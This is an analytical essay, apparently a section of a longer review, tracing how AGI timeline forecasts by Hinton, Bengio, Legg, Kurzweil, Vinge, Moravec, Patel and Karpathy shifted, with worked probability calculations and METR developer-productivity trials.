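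Hinton's April 2025 range is a year later than his May 2023 range, though PPC Land presented it as a significant acceleration from what he had said in March 2023. If the yearly chance of arrival were constant and he had learned nothing new, his range would stay the same number of years away, yet he said in the interview where he gave the 2025 range that AI had developed "even faster than I thought". His ranges may be too rough to register a change of a few years. It is also unclear how much probability they cover. Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* reports that he gave a 50% chance of superintelligence within 20 years, which would leave a 50% chance that it arrives after the range or never.

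By autumn 2026 Hinton sounded more alarmed, but the figures in the headlines were not new AGI dates. In October, *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reported his warning that perhaps only one or two years remained to prepare regulation and safety testing. At a November event in Toronto, covered by Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, Hinton conceded that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed but gave no number. The "three-year alarm bell" in Field's headline came from the other speaker, Paul Christiano, who said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

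Nearly three months after Hinton's announcement, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he had previously thought human-level AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people on most cognitive tasks, was somewhere between "a few decades and a century" away (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). He now thought it plausible within "a few years to a couple of decades". He said Hinton and LeCun shared the new range, but his statement alone does not establish that LeCun had revised his estimate.

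That August, Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he was 90% confident human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. Hinton had given the same range, but with little confidence. If Bengio split the remaining 10% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave only a 5% chance of human-level AI before August 2028, so its absence at the end of 2026 is very weak evidence about whether he was right.

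When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it had mastered language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress on deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to build into neural networks. As far as he could tell, its designers had achieved this mainly with more computation and more or better data, without any fundamentally new idea.

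Bengio told WNYC Studios that he and most of his colleagues had expected something like GPT-4 in perhaps 10 or 20 years, and human-level AI in perhaps 50. GPT-4's early arrival would by itself have shortened the second estimate only to 30 or 40 years. To reach a range of 5 to 20, Bengio also had to believe that the remaining progress would come faster than he had assumed. One reason was that scale had produced abilities in GPT-4 that he thought might need new methods. The other was his own research. For more than two years, he had been working on a way to train large networks that he thought might supply the reasoning they still lacked.

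Bengio seems not to have published a new range since. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Bengio and Hinton joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The warning is about what could follow from automation, not when human-level AI will arrive.

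### From a missed forecast to an earlier date

Lifland and Bengio both reasoned that if AI had reached a nearby milestone much sooner than they expected, their picture of its overall pace was probably wrong. Hinton's remark about five years of progress suggests something similar. The reasoning can justify a large revision. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress is fast, with AGI around 2035, and an 80% chance that it is slow, with AGI around 2070. A certain test result has a 30% chance of arriving this year if progress is fast and a 3% chance if it is slow. If the result arrives, the chance that progress is fast becomes

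0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.03) ≈ 71%

and the median drops from around 2070 to around 2035. But this works only because the forecaster has assumed that fast progress on the test goes with early AGI. If the result were equally likely in both cases, the median would not move at all.

Critics of these revisions can challenge that assumption, because AI can do well on a benchmark without AGI being any closer. Researchers can train a model for a particular test. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the MATH record rose again, to 69.6%, by June 2023. Researchers had trained GPT-4 further on mathematical text and on solutions with each step on its own line. A high score can also reflect more spending than forecasters expected, and spending can't keep growing at the same rate indefinitely.

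Progress did not exceed expectations on every measure. In Steinhardt's first contest, the score on deliberately altered images was lower than predicted. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on other measures, such as computing power. Someone who revises an AGI estimate after every surprisingly good benchmark result but ignores disappointing results will move it too far.

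The MMLU results are the best evidence against the charge that models were trained for the test. GPT-4 set the 2023 record on MMLU with only five example questions in its prompt and no additional training for the exam. Test-specific training is a poor explanation when one general-purpose model improves on exams across dozens of subjects. Bengio was responding to even broader evidence, the command of language and apparent reasoning he saw in conversation.

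Lifland's other point holds even if MATH has little to do with AGI. His late date had depended partly on his judgment of what language models would find difficult, and the MATH results showed that this judgment was unreliable. That is a reason to hold the late date less firmly, but it doesn't determine how much earlier the new one should be. One reader suggested that Lifland respond to such errors by relying more on general rates of technological progress. The reader guessed that this would give a median about 35 years away before any adjustment for the speed of machine learning, compared with 28 years for Lifland's new median.

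These four revisions are not independent evidence. Lifland was partly following Kokotajlo, and Bengio drew on Hinton's argument that digital systems have advantages over brains, though Bengio used it mainly to explain why human-level AI would soon become superhuman. All four were also reacting to the same line of language models.

New models should shorten AGI estimates less once forecasters have corrected for earlier surprises. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for the following year, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters did worse, again greatly underestimating the MMLU result. The typical forecast was much better by 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions were close to the results on most benchmarks, with a large underestimate only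 on Cybench. Forecasters who expected those scores had no reason to move their AGI dates earlier when the results came out.

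## Dates held for decades: Legg, Kurzweil and Vinge

GPT-3 and its successors surprised many forecasters, but a few people had named dates in the late 2020s long before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave a range in 1993 that ends in 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg's estimate of 2028 dates from 2009. Current forecasts fall on both sides of these dates, from Lifland's 2027 for AI that can replace AI researchers to Ord's 2038 for transformative AI. How impressive the early predictions are depends on what the three men predicted and on how many other people named years that have already passed.

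### Vinge's window

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

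Vinge's milestone is higher than AGI because it requires more than human intelligence, but he allowed more ways of reaching it. A computer network that "wakes up" would count, and so would people whose minds had been improved by biology or by a close link to a computer.

Vinge based the range largely on computer hardware. The method is to estimate how many operations per second the brain performs, then extend the trend in computing power to the year when computers match it. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. That means 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's own range, though he doesn't say he took it from there. He expected good software to come later than the hardware, after many false starts. He also mentioned a minority who thought single neurons might do far more computing than people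 assumed. If so, computers were as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, and greater-than-human intelligence might never come.

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) includes the old text alongside a comment from 2003, in which Vinge said the range was still reasonable. The range had not yet been tested, because he hadn't expected anything before 2005. He also gave what he now considered the strongest objection, that programmers might never manage to organise all that hardware into something intelligent.

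Vinge died in 2024 and never attached a probability to the range. Suppose he had given it 90%, spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, with 10% for later or never. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years have passed without the predicted event, and the bus-stop formula gives a 58% chance that it happens in the remaining four. Someone who believed in the range could still reasonably do so, but with much less confidence. His simpler forecast of "within thirty years" expired in 2023.

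### Kurzweil's 2029 and the wager

Kurzweil is famous for never changing his 2029 date, which was itself a revision of a much wider range. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil expected the point at which no reasonable expert doubts that computers can pass to come "sometime between 2020 and 2070". By 1999, he had moved to 2029, near the early end of that range.

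In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The loser must give $20,000 to a charity of the winner's choosing. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) each explained why he expected to win.

Kurzweil first estimated the brain's processing speed by multiplying a hundred billion neurons by a thousand connections each and 200 operations per second per connection. The result was 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach before 2020. He admitted that software was a harder problem than hardware. He expected researchers to solve it by working out how the brain operates, perhaps with scanners the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries within 20 to 25 years. He thought that once a machine had basic language skills, it could educate itself by reading all of human literature and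 millions of websites.

Kapor argued that the reading would fail because people learn mainly from experience, and most of what they know about bodies, places and feelings never gets written down. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, but not one that could discuss human life with a smart judge who was trying to expose it.

Kurzweil has done much better on this point, since language models learned mostly from text and can talk about nearly anything. But nobody built them by reverse-engineering the brain, and the capillary scanners don't exist, so half of his argument will have been wrong even if he wins.

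Kurzweil's own statements about the prediction have also changed. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said his 1999 prediction covered both the Turing test and AGI, meaning a computer that can do anything a human can. In 2002 he had treated these as nearly the same thing, because he believed no set of tricks could pass a proper test without fully human intelligence. Language models make that harder to believe, so he could win the bet and still have predicted AGI too early. He also told Science Friday that he had expected to need "about a trillion calculations per second", which is one 20,000th of his 2002 estimate. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, as on the graph he was describing. He kept the 2029 date but said the prediction would probably come true sooner.

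The wager is still open. In a 2025 snapshot of the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. To his credit, he hasn't tried to win on an easier test. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a looser version in 2014, he judged it inadequate and posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He had written in 1990 that decades of disputed passes would come before a real one.

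### Moravec and the price of the computer

Moravec used the same hardware method for longer than Legg, Kurzweil or Vinge, and his dates changed considerably. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how they changed.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | When it would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
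| End of the 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer, with weapons-lab levels of effort | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold, which accounts for about a quarter of the delay. In 1974 he reckoned that the price of a transistor fell a hundredfold every decade, so the higher estimate added ten years. Waiting for the price of that computing power to fall from about $3 billion to $1,000 added another 32. Together these move the date from 1984 to 2026, close to the 2030 he ended up with. About three quarters of the delay therefore came from no longer expecting anyone to pay for a giant machine. In 1974 he had imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, but AI researchers spent decades using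 computers that ran at a million operations per second.

Yudkowsky's example of a failed forecast, human-level AI by 2010, seems to come from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, where the 2010 date is for hardware. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 home machine to match it by 2030. He thought machines would surpass people within about fifty years. In his 1999 *Scientific American* article "Rise of the Robots", he said that a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities would exist by 2040. His forecast for human-level machines therefore hardly changed between 1988 and 1999, and the 2010 and 2040 dates are thirty years apart because the first was only for hardware. His real revision came before the book.

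The 1999 article shows how much the method depends on its user's judgment. Moravec started with the retina, whose circuits detect edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second. The whole brain weighs 75,000 times as much as that circuitry, so the total is roughly 10¹⁴. A typical personal computer was a million times too slow, a gap of about 20 doublings. Moravec said that computing power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, which would close the gap by about 2019. He wrote "30 or 40 years" instead, which fits the slower doubling of earlier decades.

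Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. He reported that Virginia Tech built a machine in 2004 that did over 10 trillion operations per second for about $6 million, years ahead of his 2010 date. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020 at around $10,000, does about 20 trillion. His robot forecasts have not held up. He expected that by 2010 people-sized robots with the minds of lizards would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, and that 5 billion instructions per second would be enough to run them. Desktop processors had passed that speed by 2010, but no such robot was on sale.

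### Where Legg's 2028 came from

Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, wrote that for the previous ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. That December he tried to write down a whole probability distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, but the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the mean to 2028. He said explicitly that he hadn't become more pessimistic. In his 2011 interview he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he has since given even odds of minimal AGI by that year. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* says he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 in 2009, but his post that year contains neither the term nor the 50% figure.

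Legg also projected hardware growth, expecting the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020. Unlike Moravec, he concluded that computing power was mostly no longer the obstacle and that progress depended on finding the right algorithms. He drew on neuroscience, where leading experts told him they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. The cortex was harder, but he guessed that within ten years machine-learning methods such as deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, would produce something that could stand in for it. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports a talk that October in which Legg said that many groups would be building brain-like designs by the early 2020s and that the promising ones would get time on the largest supercomputers.

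In 2009, Al Fin objected to Legg's forecast on the grounds that human intelligence isn't algorithmic, so programmers had no working template to copy, and that inventing without one takes longer. Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, asked how Legg could put 90% probability on the years 2018 to 2036 when people with similar knowledge disagreed, and named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that this was quite likely selection bias.

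The dates for some of Legg's intermediate predictions have now passed. The fastest supercomputer of 2020 reached 0.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and another passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. He was right that AI would rely heavily on large learned networks, though most of the techniques he listed fell out of use.

At the end of 2011 he added that he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed, that could also solve simple problems it hadn't seen before. By the end of 2019 researchers had built learned systems for each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them all. The usual candidate is Gato, which DeepMind, Legg's own company, published in 2022. A single network played video games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but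 it didn't process sound, so it didn't fully meet his description. Legg had predicted that somebody would build a proto-AGI by the end of 2019, so he was wrong even if, as some readers think, a determined team could have built one by then. If Gato counts, his forecast was two or three years too optimistic, a modest miss over eight years.

### What the unchanged date conceals

On 31 December 2011 Legg also restated his AGI forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the probability rises fairly quickly to a peak and then trails off slowly. If *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that logarithm, then

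- mode = e^(*μ* − *σ*²)
- median = e^*μ*
- mean = e^(*μ* + *σ*²/2)

Legg gave a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, which are enough to calculate the median of his log-normal distribution. Measured from the start of 2012 to the start of each year, the mode is 13 years and the mean is 16. The mean divided by the mode is e^(1.5*σ*²) = 16/13, so *σ*² is 0.138 and *σ* is 0.37. The median is then 13 × e^0.138, or 14.9 years, which falls at the end of 2026. Legg's 2011 estimate therefore implied about even odds of human-level AGI by then.

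It hasn't, and here is what that alone does to the forecast.

| | Median | Chance before 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast at the end of 2011 | End of 2026 | 57% |
| Updated only on non-arrival, December 2025 | 2030 | 26% |
| Updated only on non-arrival, November 2026 | Early 2031 | 15% |

Reading his dates as the middles of the years makes the last figure 14%.

In an interview with Hannah Fry, which Frontier Voices dates to December 2025, Legg gave 50% by 2028. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Going from 15% to 65% multiplies the odds by about ten. If the milestone is the same, Legg made a much bigger revision without changing his headline year than Cotra did in 2022, when she tripled her odds.

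Most of the shift seems to be recent. In December 2025, the odds at Legg's 50% were about three times the odds at 26%, a gap that had built up over fourteen years. If the chance per month had stayed constant from then on, eleven months without minimal AGI would have lowered his 50% to about 31%. He raised it to 65% instead, a further factor of four in the odds. If "by 2028" included all of 2028, the earlier factor falls to under two and the later one rises to more than six.

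These figures depend on which of Legg's 2011 forecasts is the starting point. In the interview that year, he gave 10% by 2018 and 90% by 2050, whereas his log-normal implies less than 1% by 2018 and 90% by 2036. Fitting a curve to the interview's wider range and updating it in the same way gives a median around 2036 and only a 7% chance before 2028, so the hidden revision would be larger.

The bigger worry is which milestone Legg meant. In 2011 he wrote of "human level" AGI and called the phrase "rather vague", since a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. If he meant something like minimal AGI, the calculation stands. But he now expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which in December 2025 put it at around 2031 to 2034. The fact that AGI hadn't arrived by then would alone have moved his 2011 median to 2030. So if he had meant full AGI all along,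 he had made no hidden revision towards earlier dates, and if anything a small one towards later dates. His phrase in 2009 was "roughly human level", which sounds closer to minimal AGI, but he didn't define it. The Decoder reports that he would now count minimal AGI as reached when a system passes all the typical human tasks and teams with full access to it can't find a weak point after months of looking.

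### How much credit an early date earns

Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within 20 years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), Moravec hoped for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". All of these dates passed without AGI.

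A list of forecasters who kept the same date for decades leaves out those whose dates passed without AGI, because they could no longer hold them. Suppose forty people had each picked a year at random between 1980 and 2060. On average, about three and a half would have picked a year within three years of 2030. If most forecasters later came to expect AGI around then, those three or four would seem prescient, and we would have forgotten most of the others.

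A fair test would need a list of old predictions collected regardless of how well they turned out. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed such a collection in 2012, but their analysis doesn't establish whether experts did better than amateurs. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* explains that their finding on that question came from misreading a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had reached their predictions.

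Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg all based their dates on the idea that AI would become possible around the time computing became cheap enough. Moravec, who shared this view, recalled that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed existing computers were already sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. The role of scale in language models suggests Moravec was much closer to the truth. But the three dates shouldn't count as three separate confirmations of the idea, because Vinge relied on Moravec's estimates and Legg discussed Kurzweil's growth curves in the same post as his forecast. The idea also didn't determine a particular date, since Moravec used it to reach dates ranging from 1984 to 2040.

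Legg is the only one of the three who gave enough numbers to score. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports what participants at a 2009 AGI conference expected. Their median answers gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. To provide a useful comparison with Legg's forecast, this section treats the Turing test as his milestone, although it isn't quite the same, and interpolates linearly between the survey's dates.

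So far the survey's forecast has scored better than Legg's. It gave about a 76% chance that the milestone would still be in the future at the end of 2026, while Legg's log-normal gave about 50%. If AGI arrives during 2027, Legg's forecast will score clearly better, because he gave that year 6.9% and the survey gave it 2%. If it arrives in 2045, the survey's forecast will score better by a slightly larger ratio, 1.1% to 0.3%.

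## Missing abilities as grounds for later dates: continual learning and reliability

Legg, Kurzweil and Vinge based their forecasts on growth in computing power. Two widely discussed forecasts from 2025 were based instead on what AI still couldn't do. Both rest on the argument that human workers have an ability AI models lack, that AGI requires it, and that current methods won't supply it soon, so AGI will arrive later than the models' strengths suggest.

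Someone can agree that an ability is missing and still reject the later date. Something else might substitute for it, or researchers might develop it sooner than expected. The time estimate is usually the weakest part of the argument, because nobody can extend a trend for an ability that doesn't exist yet.

### Patel on continual learning

Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast, and his guests had predicted AGI in anywhere from two to twenty years. In a June essay, Patel (2025) argued that the biggest obstacle to AGI was the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills and context on the job after training ends.

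Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and draft essays with him for his podcast. These are short, self-contained language tasks, and he rated the results five out of ten. He still hired people, because a person who starts at that level improves. His editors had noticed many small things about what he and his audience liked, whereas a model began every session with the same abilities it had at the start of the last one. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners by sending each one away after a single mistake and giving written notes to the next.

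Patel saw problems with the obvious remedies. Developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, but they would have to build tasks for each small part of an editor's job. Models picked up his preferences within a session but lost them when it ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carried forward a summary of its earlier work, but it would often undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary left out the reason for the change. He expected summaries to work even less well outside software, where people write down less of what they know.

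Patel saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models, so he expected it to take years. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

He based the first date on the four years it took language models to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For the second, he pointed out that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. That shows a lot can happen in seven years, but not how long this problem will take. In October 2025 he admitted he had no idea whether continual learning should take 5, 10 or 50 years.

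His distribution was wide, and he considered superintelligence in 2028 plausible. He thought the yearly chance of AGI would drop sharply after 2030, when companies could no longer increase training computation fourfold every year. If AGI had not arrived by then, his median would move later by more than a year for each year that passed.

### Notes, long context and many copies

Some critics thought a model could manage without continual learning if it had enough text to consult. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, argued this in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He credited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with the point that in theory everything a model needs to know about a job can go into its context window, the text it can draw on while working. Mowshowitz thought developers had put remarkably little effort into this. Better notes would fix Patel's Claude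 Code problem, because a person could have written down the missing reason. But notes wouldn't teach anyone the saxophone, so the argument works only for jobs that depend mostly on facts and instructions.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel that reinforcement learning could resemble how people learn at work, where they notice what went well or badly and adjust. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought most useful work had other bottlenecks. In software engineering, for example, AI agents couldn't match a person given three hours, mainly because they got confused or used their tools badly.

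Patel himself pointed out that models have an advantage over people, because all the copies of a model can share what each one learns. If a model needs a thousand times as many examples as a person to learn a job, a thousand copies can do the job, pool their experience, and learn it in the same time as a person. This works for whatever accountants everywhere have in common, but it doesn't help much with the tastes of one podcaster, who makes a limited number of episodes.

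In his reply to Patel, Kokotajlo agreed with him about taxes but gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then, so an innovation that seemed likely to take until 2032 would arrive within months. Greenblatt thought AI would probably automate AI research completely before it matched the best people at learning from few examples. If so, automating AI research, the step that matters most, doesn't require continual learning. Yet Greenblatt's median for dramatic change was about 2032, roughly the same date as Patel's but for different reasons.

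Patel hadn't changed his estimate by December 2025. Companies were paying for models to be specially trained to use web browsers and Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes him arguing that either models would soon learn such things on the job, making the training pointless, or AGI was not imminent. He expected AI companies to release early versions of continual learning in 2026, but thought the human-level kind might take another 5 to 10 years. That range, roughly 2030 to 2035, includes his earlier date of 2032.

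### Karpathy's decade and the arithmetic of reliability

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, gave Patel his estimate in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. People in the industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy said "decade of agents" was more accurate. He meant agents that an employer could use in place of an employee or intern. He said existing agents couldn't fill that role because they weren't intelligent enough, handled images and computers poorly, and forgot what people told them. He thought solving these problems would take about ten years.

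When Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said the problems were difficult but solvable. He had watched other people's predictions for about 15 years, he said, and "it just feels like a decade to me". Fortune (2025) reported that he described his timeline as five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, implying that those predictions were one to two years. Mowshowitz thought a decade was far too long for useful agents but less unreasonable for full AGI, and suspected that Karpathy's definition of an agent amounted to AGI.

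Karpathy had reasons to be cautious. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, years before language models made that practical. According to Ojha's *Building Ghosts, Not Summoning God*, he learned at Tesla that each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last.

Long tasks require very high reliability at each step. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *pⁿ*.

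| Success rate per step | Chance of 100 steps without a mistake | Number of steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails nearly two thirds of 100-step tasks. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the tasks it can complete about ten times longer. If every nine took a year of work, the length of task the agent completes half the time would grow from 69 steps to nearly 7,000 in two years, so progress need not be slow even if each nine takes the same effort.

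The calculation also assumes that a single mistake ruins the task. People often make several mistakes on a long task and still finish it, because they notice and fix them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. That is the same gain as raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, though the repairs take some extra work. Patel had seen models correct themselves in 2025, when their written reasoning showed them abandoning an unproductive approach and trying another.

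Mistakes aren't independent either. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may get dozens of steps wrong in one attempt and none in the next. If its mistakes cluster like this, it completes more of its attempts than the 37% expected from independent mistakes at the same average error rate.

How well an agent recovers from a mistake depends on whether it can detect the mistake and undo it. A coding agent can run a test and see it fail, but an agent preparing taxes may get no sign that it has misclassified an expense, and an agent that emails the wrong person can't unsend the message. Coding agents could therefore become reliable long before agents that do other office work.

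### METR's trials with software developers

If unreliability and missing context limit AI's usefulness, skilled people should run into both at work. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this for METR between February and June 2025 in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When allowed to use AI, the developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

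Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also said it didn't use what people working on the project knew but hadn't written down. They slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. All this fits Patel's argument, although Becker and colleagues called their evidence about causes speculative. The setting was also unusually hard for AI, since the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The researchers expected that more reliable models could speed up even these developers.

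In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten had taken part in the first trial, and AI now cut their task times by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

Both intervals include zero effect, and METR thinks the estimates are probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made developers less willing to accept the restriction. The refusals show how attached developers had become to the tools, but not how much time the tools saved, because developers in the first trial had thought they were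 faster with AI when they were slower.

Other methods gave larger and less reliable figures. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an engineer would have needed, without AI, for tasks that seven METR staff had done with Claude Code in January. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had taken, which METR treats as a rough upper limit. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers early that year. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains.

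Anyone who pushed back an AGI date in July 2025 because of the 19% slowdown METR measured was relying on a test of tools that were replaced by better ones within months. The gap between the time people thought they had saved and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

### Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents

In October 2025 Karpathy found coding agents of little use for nanochat, an 8,000-line program for building a small version of ChatGPT. They kept trying to put in a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own. By early 2026 he thought the latest agents, particularly Claude and Codex, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*.

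On 25 February Karpathy wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*. He attributed the change to better quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity. In a later interview, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected the agent. In May he joined the Anthropic team that trains the base versions of Claude, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

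None of these statements gives a new date for AGI or for an agent that could replace an employee. Karpathy changed his mind about how reliable agents are at programming, where they can test their own work. This change isn't a documented revision of his ten-year estimate, which also covered computer use and continual learning. Wiblin called the change a complete reversal of Karpathy's view of agents, but added that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

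### Patel's reversal

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* reviews an August 2026 debate in which Patel was still arguing the more sceptical side against Greenblatt. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said it was "at least the better part of a decade" away.

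Such an AI would presumably have to learn on the job as well as a good employee does. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do this by 2032. He has therefore moved to an earlier date for a more demanding milestone, though he didn't give a probability for 2030.

Progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had taken 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Patel argued that AI research suits models even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, which they can measure. He also cited METR's November finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, largely because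 of AI.

Patel still holds his premise about learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, he said models still lack basic learning abilities, do almost everything worse than people, and can't work as his video editor. But he dropped the assumption that human researchers, working at their usual pace, would have to supply the missing abilities. He now expects AIs doing research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Kokotajlo had made essentially this argument in his reply to Patel's 2025 essay, so Patel had mostly gained evidence since then that AI could do this kind of work. Mowshowitz complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that people revising their dates that November had had enough evidence to do so months earlier.

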